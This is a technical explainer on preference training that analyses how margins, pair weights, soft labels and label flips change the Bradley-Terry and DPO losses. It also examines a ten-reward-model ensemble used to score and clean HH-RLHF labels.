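# Estimating preference strength with models: adaptive margins, pair weights and label flips in preference training

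## How preference pairs train a model and where strength enters

Preference training adjusts a language model so that its answers match what people prefer. It usually follows a stage in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Most datasets record only that label, so a pair in which one answer is slightly better phrased looks the same as a pair in which one answer is right and the other dangerous. Some labels are also wrong. Some methods try to address these problems by using a model to estimate preference strength, meaning how much better the chosen response is, and then changing how the pair counts in training. Each method slightly changes the same standard loss.

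### From pairs to a loss

The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The first step turns on the reward gap,

d = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r),

where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected one and r the score. A negative gap means that the model disagrees with the label. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap into the probability that a person picks the chosen response. That probability is σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), the sigmoid of the gap, which is one half at a gap of zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The Bradley-Terry loss is minus its logarithm:

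L = −log σ(d).

Training moves the model against the slope of the loss. The slope of −log σ(d) with respect to d is −σ(−d), so each pair pushes its own gap upward with a force of σ(−d). The force falls as the gap grows, from 0.95 at a gap of −3, where the model ranks the pair wrongly, to 0.5 at zero and 0.05 at 3, where the model ranks it comfortably right.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. RLHF penalises the language model (the policy, in this literature) for drifting away from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model. Under that penalty the best policy for any given reward has a closed form, and solving it for the reward gives

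r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to a response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets how strongly the penalty binds. The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels in the gap:

d = β log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)].

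This is the implicit reward gap, and putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives direct preference optimization, or DPO. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) sets β to 0.1. At that value, an implicit gap of 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by e^10, about 22,000. That factor is less extreme than it sounds because these are probabilities of whole responses, often hundreds of tokens long. At the first training step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit gap is zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap therefore has a magnitude of 0.5 for every pair, whatever it contains.

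### What the standard loss does with strength

In the formula, the label only determines which response is y_c. Two pairs with the same gap therefore receive the same push, even if one preference was slight and the other strong. A single label also doesn't set a gap at which the push should stop. The loss keeps falling as d grows, so it favors as wide a gap for a slight preference as for a strong one.

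Strength can still get in through repetition. Suppose a fraction q of people prefer the first response. Averaged over their votes, the loss is lowest at

d* = log [q / (1 − q)],

as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives for DPO. A 70% majority gives a gap of 0.85 and a 95% majority a gap of 2.94. With many votes per pair, then, plain Bradley-Terry training would recover graded gaps without help. Most pairs get one vote. In that case, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out, training has to rely on the model's generalization between comparisons: similar pairs with conflicting labels hold each other's gaps down, provided the network represents them as similar.

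The Bradley-Terry gap measures how reliably people would choose the same response, which is not quite the same as how much better that response is. The two seem to be correlated. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants repeated 75 comparisons in a second session. They picked the same side again 73.9% of the time when they had first said "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had said "slightly better". The second figure comes from only 29 comparisons, so the difference could be chance.

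### Four operations on a pair

A developer can use an estimate of preference strength in four ways. The table gives the loss for each, the force that loss puts on the gap, and the value of that force for a pair whose gap is currently 1.

| Operation | Loss | Force on the gap | At d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −log σ(d) | σ(−d) | 0.269 |
| Pair weight, w = 0.5 | −w log σ(d) | w σ(−d) | 0.134 |
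| Margin, m = 2 | −log σ(d − m) | σ(m − d) | 0.731 |
| Soft label, q = 0.8 | −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d) | q − σ(d) | 0.069 |
| Label flip | −log σ(−d) | −σ(d) | −0.731 |

A pair weight multiplies the pair's loss and therefore its gradient. A positive weight scales the gradient without changing its direction, and a weight of zero drops the pair.

A margin m is an amount subtracted from the score gap d inside the loss, so that the model must separate the two responses further before the push on the pair fades. The push changes from σ(−d) to σ(m − d), which equals one half at d = m instead of at d = 0. A margin of 3 roughly doubles the push on a pair whose gap is zero, from 0.5 to 0.95, but multiplies it by more than ten on a pair whose gap is already 3. A weight of 3 triples the push on both pairs. Margins mainly affect pairs that the model already ranks correctly, spreading their scores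 further apart.

A soft label replaces the certain label "chosen is better" with a target probability q. One term of the loss then raises the gap d with strength q σ(−d), and the other lowers it with strength (1 − q) σ(d). Since σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d), the net upward push is q − σ(d). This is zero at the finite gap log [q/(1 − q)], which is 1.39 for q = 0.8, and training on the pair shrinks any larger gap. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) relates this loss, known as conservative DPO, to label smoothing, an older remedy for overfitting to noisy labels.

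Researchers disagree about what a soft label should do at q = 0.5. The formula above pulls the gap to zero, so the model learns that the two responses are equally good. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that such pairs cause unnecessary updates. It multiplies the gap inside the loss by 2q − 1, which makes the force (2q − 1) σ(−(2q − 1)d). This force is zero for an even pair, so the model learns nothing from it, much as if the pair's weight were zero.

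A label flip swaps the chosen and rejected responses, which is the limiting case q = 0. In the example, it turns an upward push of 0.269 into a downward push of 0.731. The push changes by exactly 1 at any gap, more than any margin or milder soft label can change it, so flipping a correct label is the most harmful mistake on the list.

### Ratings from people: Llama 2

The practice of feeding strength into the loss of a large chat model starts, for present purposes, with *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier generation of its models. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or that they were unsure). The rating set the margin. Meta tried a small scale and a large one and measured how often the helpfulness reward model agreed with the human choice on held-out pairs,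 in per cent:

| Margins, from clearest to closest rating | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small: 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The large margin had modest effects, gaining 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and losing 0.2 on the closest. The closest pairs have a margin of zero on both scales, so the larger scale left their loss function unchanged. Their small decline presumably comes from clearer pairs having more influence on the shared network. The margin also pushed scores toward the extremes, in what *Llama 2* calls a binary split pattern. The report warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift.

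Later comparisons on human ratings do not settle which operation is best. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on pairs rated from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better response, the models trained with the plain loss and with the rating as a margin both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the rating as a pair weight scored 92.7. They note that a weight, unlike a margin, does not assume that the two responses' scores should differ by at least the rating. When they applied the same three losses to DPO, the resulting models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

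*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares margins, weights and soft labels on the same ratings with three smaller base models. By RewardBench average, margins did best on Llama, weights on Mistral and soft labels on Zephyr. Because the ordering changes with the base model, these results give little reason to prefer any of the three. The researchers' more basic objection is that nobody has a model of how people assign these ratings, so developers choose the margins and probabilities by hand. They propose learning the boundaries between rating levels from the data, which did better than all three methods on Llama but not on the other two base models.

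According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that annotators still chose among four levels of preference strength, and that training kept only the pairs they rated "significantly better" or "better". The rating, which had previously set a margin, now gave each pair a weight of one or zero.

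### When nobody rated the pairs

Llama-style strength ratings are uncommon. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the most common practice as reducing whatever ratings people gave to chosen and rejected, and many datasets never recorded more than that. Collecting strength takes extra annotation effort, and people are not very good at reporting it. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* data, annotators agreed only moderately on direction and strength together before cleaning, and 22% of the samples averaged out to no preference.

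Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, identify two sources from which developers take pair-specific margins: scores given by people or language models, and the outputs of learned reward models. Reward models are appealing because they can score every pair in an existing dataset with no new annotation, and the gap between the two scores in a pair is already on the scale that the loss uses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used an ensemble of ten reward models in this way.

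A large positive gap at least agrees with the label, but a small or negative one is harder to interpret. The label may be wrong, the two responses may be nearly equal, or the model may not yet be able to make the distinction that the annotator made.

Wrong labels come in two kinds, which do very different damage. Random errors occur regardless of a pair's content, and *Provably Robust DPO* models them as flips with a fixed probability. If 20% of labels flip this way, a pair on which 95% of people would agree shows 77% agreement, and the gap that best fits its labels shrinks from 2.94 to 1.21. The gap keeps the same sign at any flip rate below one half, so a model trained on enough such data can still rank pairs correctly and help identify the bad labels. Afsharrad and colleagues found that replacing a quarter of their labels at random left their reward model about as accurate as before.

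Systematic label error follows a feature of the responses, such as length. For example, 60% of careful readers might prefer the shorter answer in each of a set of pairs, but hurried annotators might switch to the longer one in 30% of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen the shorter. The recorded share for the shorter answer is then 42%, so the gap that best fits the labels changes sign. A model that fits these labels well will have a positive gap on the wrong labels and a negative gap on those that correctly favor the shorter answer. If the model grades its own training labels, it could therefore reinforce its own biases.

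It is not always obvious which sort of error a dataset has. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. If the order on the screen caused this difference, the resulting errors are close to random for a reward model that scores each response separately, because its input does not include the order. But stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case many of the apparent errors were correct labels.

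Two nearly equal responses produce a small gap even when the label is correct. *ROPO* (2024), a study of DPO under label noise, shows that clean and mislabelled pairs also become harder to tell apart as the true preference approaches 50%. A soft label or a low weight suits such a pair better than a flip, which would replace one arbitrary label with another.

The gap between a model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses can also be negative because the model has not learned the distinction that annotators made. *Llama 2* reports that Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and tested both on the same helpfulness pairs. On pairs that annotators had rated "significantly better", the helpfulness model matched the human choice 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%. The labels were the same, so the difference comes from the models. If Meta had flipped every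 pair on which the safety model's gap was negative, at least 16 in every 100 of these pairs would have lost a label that matched the helpfulness model's ranking. It is sensible to keep the labels on such pairs and train on them with the plain loss, or even give them more weight, but the gap alone does not show which pairs they are.

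## Ten reward models scoring the data they were trained on

Researchers at Fudan University tested how well the score gaps from a group of reward models separate wrong labels from right ones. They introduced their measure in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* in January 2024, and *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presented it again that November with further analysis. Their main dataset was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, about 170,000 pairs of assistant answers that people compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. They held back a tenth for validation and trained on the remaining 151,000 or so. They also used OpenAI's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

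### The measure

The group trained ten reward models, all built on Llama-2-7B, on the same pairs with the same labels. Only the order of the data changed from one run to the next. Each model m then gave a reward gap d_{i,m} for each pair i, and the group took the mean and standard deviation of the ten gaps:

μ_i = (1/M) Σ_m d_{i,m}

s_i = √[(1/M) Σ_m (d_{i,m} − μ_i)²], with M = 10.

The mean μ_i estimates preference strength, and s_i is the spread. Raw scores from different models have no common zero, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. Taking the gap between the two scores in a pair cancels each model's arbitrary offset.

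Wang and colleagues print three examples:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address, with a warning that it may be wrong | 9.16 | 0.99 |

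Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of −5.86 means that about one person in 350 would pick "That's a tough one" over the study advice, so the label is almost certainly a mistake. But the two outer examples are extreme. When the researchers sorted the pairs by mean gap and split them into twenty groups, the group averages ranged only from about −2 to about 4, so most pairs are harder to judge than these two.

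### A quarter of the training labels

The mean gap is below zero on about 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs and about 15% of the summarization pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) reports similar shares from its own reward model, 25% and 20%.

An error rate of a quarter is plausible for such data. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 60% to 70% between crowdworkers. If annotators err independently with probability e, two of them agree on a fraction 1 − 2e(1 − e) of pairs, so 60% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 28%, and 70% agreement to about 18%. But many of these errors would be random choices between nearly equal answers, so nobody could confidently call the resulting labels wrong.

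Other methods give different numbers for HH-RLHF. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro examine 1,490 random training pairs, each next to a similar pair whose label seemed to conflict with it. Gemini faulted the label in 14.9% of them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, and flagged 38.97% of samples. They counted each of the 321,600 responses as a separate sample, so their method can flag a mediocre answer even if it was the better one in its pair. The Fudan figure is best understood as the share of pairs that the ensemble ranks opposite to their labels, which may differ from the share that are mislabeled.

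### When a label has trained its own judge

Every label in the training set helped train the ten models that later scored it. This should make negative gaps rarer, because the loss pushes each pair's gap upward. At a gap of −5.86, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.997, almost the maximum of 1.

The gap can stay negative because the same network is also trained on all the other pairs. At the group's batch size of 32, one pass through the training set takes about 4,700 steps, and each pair contributes to just one of them. If thousands of similar pairs favor specific advice over a noncommittal answer, one update in the other direction changes little. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It randomly flipped labels in four preference datasets and found that reward models performed about as well as before until 30% to 40% of the labels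 were flipped.

A negative gap on a training pair is therefore, if anything, stronger evidence against the label than the same gap on a new pair, because the models rank the pair against its label even after training on that label. Positive gaps are less reliable, since a model that trains for long enough can memorize a wrong label and give the pair a positive gap, as it would a correctly labeled one. In the Fudan experiments, a standard reward model's accuracy on validation pairs peaked at around 4,500 steps, close to the end of the first pass through the data, and then fell, which Wang and colleagues attribute to fitting noise. An ensemble trained for several passes would probably give fewer pairs a negative gap, even though the labels were no better.

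Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a newer open model, with DPO for one pass over HH-RLHF and tracked about 3,900 pairs whose labels Gemini had judged wrong. Late in the run, the model ranked 41% of these pairs as labelled, against 71% of a clean comparison group. Some of this difference could come from using the same Qwen model to pick candidates for Gemini. But the model's agreement with the labels rose steadily on the candidates that Gemini cleared, so the screening alone does not explain the difference.

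This supports the Fudan group's premise that a model can train on a wrong label and still rank the pair correctly. It also shows that the sign of the gap is a rough test, since 41% of the wrong labels in that run had a positive gap and 29% of the clean ones had a negative gap. If 15% of all labels are wrong and these rates hold throughout, about 33% of pairs would have a negative gap, and only about a quarter of those would have a wrong label. The mean of ten reward models should do better than one DPO policy, but false alarms will be common under any method when most labels are correct.

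Scoring each pair with a model that was not trained on it would prevent memorization, but it would not help with systematic label error, because the model would still learn that error from the other pairs.

### What the spread measures

The ten models have the same base model and the same labels, so they can also make the same mistakes. Each gap can be written as

d_{i,m} = t_i + b_i + e_{i,m},

where t_i is the true preference strength, b_i is the error common to all ten models, and e_{i,m} is what is peculiar to one of them. Averaging shrinks only the last term. With ten models, the standard error of the mean is a third of the spread, or 0.25 for the study-advice pair. The common error b_i passes into the mean in full and has no effect on the spread. A small spread therefore shows that another run with the same base model and data would give a similar gap, but it gives no protection against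 an error that all ten runs share.

Wang and colleagues averaged the spread within each of their twenty groups and found a U-shape across the ranking, with the largest values at both ends. They attribute this to high uncertainty in scoring at the extremes. Their explanation holds for the size of the gap but not for its direction. None of ten values can lie more than three standard deviations from their mean, so all ten gaps for the home-address pair must be above 6, and all ten for the study-advice pair must be below −3. For the running pair, where the spread is only 0.22, some of the gaps must be positive and others negative.

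A difference in scale between the models could produce this pattern. If one model's gaps are all 10% wider than another's, the two differ by 0.01 on a pair with a gap of 0.1 and by 0.9 on a pair with a gap of 9. In the two extreme examples, the spread is 13% and 11% of the mean, which fits this explanation, but two pairs are too few to establish it. The *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned* says that all ten scores have been released for every response, so anyone could rescale the models' scores and check whether the U flattens. Until someone does, a high spread is a poor reason to discard a pair, because the pairs with the highest spread may be those where all the models agree on the better response.

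### The check against GPT-4

To compare the ensemble with an outside labeler, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the HH-RLHF validation set. They sorted the pairs by mean gap, divided them into groups of 500, and measured how often GPT-4 picked the same response as the original annotator. The two agreed on 16.4% of pairs in the group with the lowest mean gap, 54.4% in the group nearest zero, and 95.6% in the group with the highest.

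The sizes of the gaps look reasonable too. An agreement rate q corresponds to a gap of log [q/(1 − q)], which gives −1.63, 0.18 and 3.08 for these rates. The ensemble's mean gaps for the groups ranged from about −2 to about 4, only a little more extreme than GPT-4's agreement would justify.

The ensemble had not trained on the validation pairs, so memorization cannot explain the trend. But a developer would want to correct the training pairs, which this check did not cover. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored 512 HH-RLHF training pairs with a single reward model and asked GPT-4 to compare each pair twelve times. GPT-4 matched the label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. It was also more consistent on the larger gaps, giving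 the same verdict all twelve times on more than half of the top fifth but on fewer than 40% of the bottom fifth. Lin and colleagues ranked pairs by the absolute size of the gap, so their top fifth would include any pairs on which the model strongly contradicted the label. Such pairs presumably lowered the 83% figure.

The agreement of 0.164 applies only to the 500 pairs with the lowest mean gaps, about 3% of the validation set, whereas a quarter of the training pairs have a negative mean gap. Agreement rises from 16% in the lowest group to about half in the group nearest zero. Treating every negative gap as a wrong label would therefore overrule many labels that GPT-4 endorses.

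The check also relies on GPT-4 as a substitute for human judges. In describing how they compared the outputs of trained models, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 91% of the time and that the annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time. The second figure is far above the 60% to 70% agreement they cite for crowdworkers on preference data, so the comparisons were probably easier or the annotators more careful. On HH-RLHF pairs, GPT-4 may well agree with people less than 91% of the time.

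Random mistakes by GPT-4 would make the trend look weaker than it is, because they pull agreement toward one half in every group. If GPT-4 erred at random on 9% of the pairs in the lowest group, the original labels there would be right about 9% of the time instead of 16%.

Errors shared by GPT-4 and the reward models are more worrying, because they could produce the trend. In the study-advice example, the better answer is also much longer, so a judge biased toward length would also prefer it. The evaluation prompt told GPT-4 to ignore length, and the group randomized the order of the responses, but neither step removes other preferences that GPT-4 and the reward models may share. The group's supervised fine-tuning data consisted of 96,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with OpenAI's ChatGPT. If the reward models started from the model fine-tuned on this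 data, as is common, they had already been trained on answers from a model related to GPT-4.

The prompt also asks GPT-4 to judge helpfulness and harmlessness together, while HH-RLHF has separate sets of pairs for each. GPT-4 could therefore disagree with an annotator who correctly chose the more helpful answer, because it was also weighing harm. The prompt allowed ties, and the released file has no GPT-4 label for some validation pairs. If those are the ties, the group near zero is missing its most evenly matched pairs, and the 0.544 measured on the rest is little evidence about them.

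Newer judge models still disagree about which HH-RLHF labels are wrong. Song and colleagues repeated part of their audit on test pairs, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Any two of these models agreed on only 60% to 68% of the cases. The task was harder than picking the better response, since the judge could call either of two labels wrong, both or neither, and the models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. Even so, the number of labels judged wrong depends heavily on the model used.

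### Retraining on each tenth

The Fudan group also tested the ranking without GPT-4. They split the training set into tenths by mean gap, trained a reward model from scratch on each tenth, and measured its accuracy on validation pairs with the original human labels. The models trained on the lowest two tenths scored below chance, those trained on the next two scored about at chance, and the rest scored above it. When the group instead started with the lowest-ranked pairs and added data in steps up the ranking, it took a substantial amount of good data to overcome the harm from the lowest pairs.

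A model trained on random labels should score near 50% on the validation set. The model trained on the lowest fifth scored below that, so the labels in that fifth must contradict the validation labels in a consistent way that a model can learn. The lowest fifth therefore can't consist only of pairs that were too close to call.

The contradicting labels may still be correct. The ensemble ranked these pairs low because their labels go against the main patterns in the dataset, and the validation labels follow the same patterns. If hurried annotators had favored longer answers throughout, the lowest tenths would include many careful labels that favor shorter ones. A model trained only on those careful labels would learn to prefer short answers and score below chance on validation.

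Such conflicts could arise in HH-RLHF because it combines helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and the two aims sometimes favor opposite answers to similar requests. Lin and colleagues count 118,000 helpfulness pairs and 42,000 harmlessness pairs in its training set. Wang and colleagues themselves suspect that the two aims conflict in training. A correct preference for a refusal could therefore get a low score from models that have mostly learned to reward full answers. The evidence that most labels at the very bottom are errors comes from GPT-4's verdicts, not from the retraining.

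The top tenth did not produce the best model either. Its training loss fell faster than that of the other groups while its validation loss rose, which is a sign of overfitting. The researchers suggest that the model was learning surface patterns. A model can tell a refusal from a home address without understanding much about what makes an answer good. A pair with a correct label and a very strong preference can therefore be less useful for training than a pair ranked lower.

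## Flipping, softening and adding margins to the scored data

Wang and colleagues at Fudan next used the mean gaps to change how each pair counts in training. They trained new reward models on the adjusted HH-RLHF and summarization data, compared them with a model trained on the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and trained chat models against each one. They had also tried older methods for learning from noisy labels, but found that these fit preference data poorly because the methods typically treat every label as equally likely to be wrong.

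### The treatments

In the table, d is the gap that the new reward model gives a pair and μ is the ensemble's mean gap for the same pair.

| Treatment | What it does | Loss on an affected pair |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | Swaps the labels of the lowest-ranked pairs (10% of HH-RLHF, 5% of the summarization data) | −log σ(−d) |
| Label smoothing | Gives a slice of the ranking one fixed soft label q | −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d) |
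| Adaptive margin | Uses μ as the margin on every pair | −log σ(d − μ) |
| Flip plus margin | Flips the lowest-ranked pairs, then adds the margin to all | −log σ(μ − d) on flipped pairs |
| LSAM (label smoothing using adaptive margin) | Uses σ(μ) as the soft label on every pair | −σ(μ) log σ(d) − σ(−μ) log σ(−d) |

In the smoothing experiments, the values of α make more sense as the probability that the recorded label is right, which is what α means in the LSAM formula. In the printed smoothing loss, α is instead the weight on the reversed label, so α = 0.05 would leave a label almost unchanged. But the group used 0.05 and 0.2 on the lowest tenth of pairs, where it wanted to correct the labels, and 0.8 on the highest tenth, where it trusted them. If α is the probability that the label is right, smoothing pulls the lowest tenth toward a gap of −2.94 (for α = 0.05) or −1.39 (for α = 0.2), and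 the highest tenth toward 1.39.

The group picked these numbers by hand, as is common. In *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, Huang, Sharma and Mao object that developers often choose smoothing parameters by rules of thumb, and propose setting them based on confidence. LSAM also avoids a hand-picked value, because each pair's mean gap determines its soft label.

The group's January 2024 report has a similar-sounding method called "soft label + margin". It smooths the label and also adds a separate margin term, which LSAM does not have. The extra term changes the gap at which training on a pair stops. With a soft label of 0.8 and a margin of 4 inside the sigmoid, the gradient reaches zero at a gap of 5.39. Under LSAM, a mean gap of 4 gives a target of exactly 4.

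The later paper does not always distinguish the two treatments. Its tables of sample answers still use the old name, and its account of the highest tenth describes LSAM as smoothing at 0.8 combined with a margin. Some results under the LSAM heading may therefore come from the older treatment.

### When flipping reduces errors

Flipping labels reduces errors only if more than half of the flipped labels were wrong. If a fraction w of them were wrong before the flip, a fraction 1 − w are wrong after it, so flipping a share k of the dataset changes the overall error rate by k(1 − 2w).

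GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest mean gaps. If GPT-4 was right each time, w is 0.836 for those pairs. If w were the same for a tenth of a dataset, flipping the labels in that tenth would lower the dataset's error rate by 6.7 percentage points, for example from 25% to about 18%.

That is probably too optimistic for the group's flips. The lowest tenth reaches further up the ranking than those 500 pairs, so it contains a larger share of correct labels. The 16.4% also comes from validation pairs, while the group flipped training pairs. Still, w could fall a lot before reaching one half, so flipping the lowest tenth probably removed more errors than it added, at least by GPT-4's standards.

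Flipping every pair with a negative mean gap would be riskier. In the validation group nearest zero, GPT-4 agreed with 54.4% of the labels, so flipping those pairs would slightly increase errors. The risk is greater when the detector is less accurate. In the DPO run that Song and colleagues tracked, 59% of the wrong labels and 29% of the clean ones had a negative gap. If 15% of labels were wrong, flipping every negative-gap pair would raise the error rate to about 31%.

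Wang and colleagues support flipping labels with a second experiment. They took the two lowest-scoring tenths of the training pairs, flipped the labels, and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. These models did about as well on the validation set as models trained on normal data, and they take this as proof that the pairs contain useful information.

This result follows almost directly from the earlier one, in which models trained on the same pairs with their original labels scored below chance. Flipping every label in a training set only reverses the sign of the gap inside the loss, so a reward model can fit the flipped labels by learning the same scores with the opposite sign. If it scored 40% on validation before, it should score about 60% afterwards. The experiment confirms that the lowest-ranked labels contradict the validation labels, but it adds little evidence about which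 labels are correct.

Flipping can also erase real disagreement. Suppose 88% of annotators prefer one kind of answer and 12% prefer another. Plain training on their labels settles at a gap of about 2. If the ensemble has learned this pattern, it gives the minority's pairs a mean gap of about −2, low enough to put many of them in the bottom tenth. If a developer flips all of the minority's labels, the data looks unanimous and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. That is fine if the 12% chose carelessly, but it overstates the preference if they meant their choices.

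### Where the margin belongs

Both of the group's papers print the adaptive margin loss as

L = −[log σ(d) − μ] = −log σ(d) + μ.

The ensemble calculated μ before this training began, so μ is a constant and has no gradient. Adding it to the loss changes the reported value but not the training. Larger margins do produce larger losses in the printed formula, but it does not follow that they produce wider gaps, contrary to Wang and colleagues' explanation.

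Meta's form for Llama 2, which the group cites as its model, puts the margin inside the sigmoid:

L = −log σ(d − μ).

Here the margin does affect the gradient. EasyDeL, an open-source training library, also subtracts the margin inside the sigmoid. The misplaced term in the Fudan formula is most likely a typesetting error. Readers can confirm which version the experiments used by checking the loss function in the group's code repository, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), which has included its reward-model training code since January 2024.

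If the group trained with the printed loss, its margin runs were repeats of the baseline, and any difference in their results would reflect only variation between identical runs. The rest of this section assumes the margin was inside.

The next table shows how hard each treatment pushes on the group's three example pairs when the new model's gap is zero, roughly where training starts. Positive values mean a push toward the recorded label, and negative values mean a push against it.

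| Treatment | Study advice (μ = −5.86) | Running routine (μ = 0.0027) | Home address (μ = 9.16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Label flip, lowest 10% | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.9999 |
| Flip plus margin | −0.997 | 0.50 | 0.9999 |
| LSAM | −0.497 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

Meta's margins came from human ratings and were never negative, so at a gap of zero they could only raise the push, from 0.5 to as much as 0.95. A margin estimated by a model can be negative, which lowers the push. In this example, the noncommittal answer to the question about studying initially has almost no influence on training. The adaptive margin therefore also acts as a pair weight that depends on how strongly the ensemble agrees with the label.

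This protection weakens as training goes on. If the new model learns from other pairs to prefer the study advice and its gap reaches −5.86, the margin loss pushes it back toward the wrong label with a force of 0.5, which is half the push of the plain loss but still substantial. This is consistent with the group's observation that the margin does not stop a model from learning noisy labels, and that accuracy can still fall late in training.

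Adding the margin also counts the same labels twice, once through the ensemble and once directly. In the example of annotators who split 88% to 12%, training without a margin gives a score gap of 2. The ensemble has learned this gap, so the margin is 2 for the majority's pairs and −2 for the minority's. Training on the same labels with these margins gives a gap of 4. The ranking stays the same, but the differences between scores double. If a developer then trains a policy with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, this doubling has the same effect as halving the penalty.

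Wang and colleagues conclude that the margin benefits all preference data. Their evidence includes a slight improvement on the pairs 30% to 40% of the way up the ranking, where the two responses are hard to tell apart. But the mean gaps there are close to zero, so the margin barely changes the loss, and the improvement could easily be chance.

### LSAM as a copy of the ensemble

Under LSAM, the push on a pair is σ(μ) − σ(d). It is zero when d = μ, where the loss is lowest. A new reward model that fits the LSAM loss perfectly therefore gives every pair the same gap that the ensemble gave it.

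The human label influences the new model only through its earlier effect on the ensemble. Swapping chosen and rejected in the file changes the sign of both d and μ, so the two terms of the loss trade places and the total stays the same. This kind of training is called distillation, in which a student model trains to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, or here of ten teachers.

Wang and colleagues describe the treatment differently, saying it reduces noise and teaches the model stronger distinctions. Distillation explains both effects. About a quarter of the HH-RLHF training pairs have a negative mean gap, so their soft labels are below one half and LSAM trains the new model to rank those pairs opposite to their recorded labels. A perfect copy of the ensemble would agree with only about 75% of the labels in its training set. LSAM therefore reverses far more labels than the flip treatment,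 but most of these reversals are mild. For example, a mean gap of −0.5 gives a soft label of 0.38.

Softening is gentler than flipping, which is an advantage because a soft label only needs to be about as confident as it should be, while a flipped label needs to be more likely right than wrong. The ensemble's mean gaps give roughly the right confidence for the validation pairs, as the comparison with GPT-4's agreement rates showed. In the example of split annotators, LSAM settles at a gap of 2, as plain training would, but each pair now provides the estimated preference strength instead of a single vote.

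The student can gain the benefit of averaging ten models while needing only the compute to run one, but it can also learn any errors that all ten share. The study does not separate these effects, because it did not train a student on one teacher instead of ten or use the ensemble's average directly as the reward. If a student trained on one teacher did as well, the improvement would come from soft labels in general rather than from having ten estimates of preference strength.

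The group tested the treatments on separate slices of the data. On the highest-scoring tenth, label smoothing counters the overfitting that the plain loss allows, because the loss cannot fall below about 0.50 when the soft label is 0.8. Smoothing helped early in training, but accuracy declined later. The margin alone helped slightly, and combining the two, which the paper calls LSAM, worked best. LSAM also worked best on the lowest-scoring tenth after the group flipped that tenth's labels.

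### Accuracy of the new reward models

To see whether the treatments reduced overfitting on HH-RLHF, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on three versions of the validation set. One had the original human labels, one had GPT-4's labels, and the third kept only the pairs where the two matched. Accuracy was mostly between 66% and 71% on the first two and around 80% on the third.

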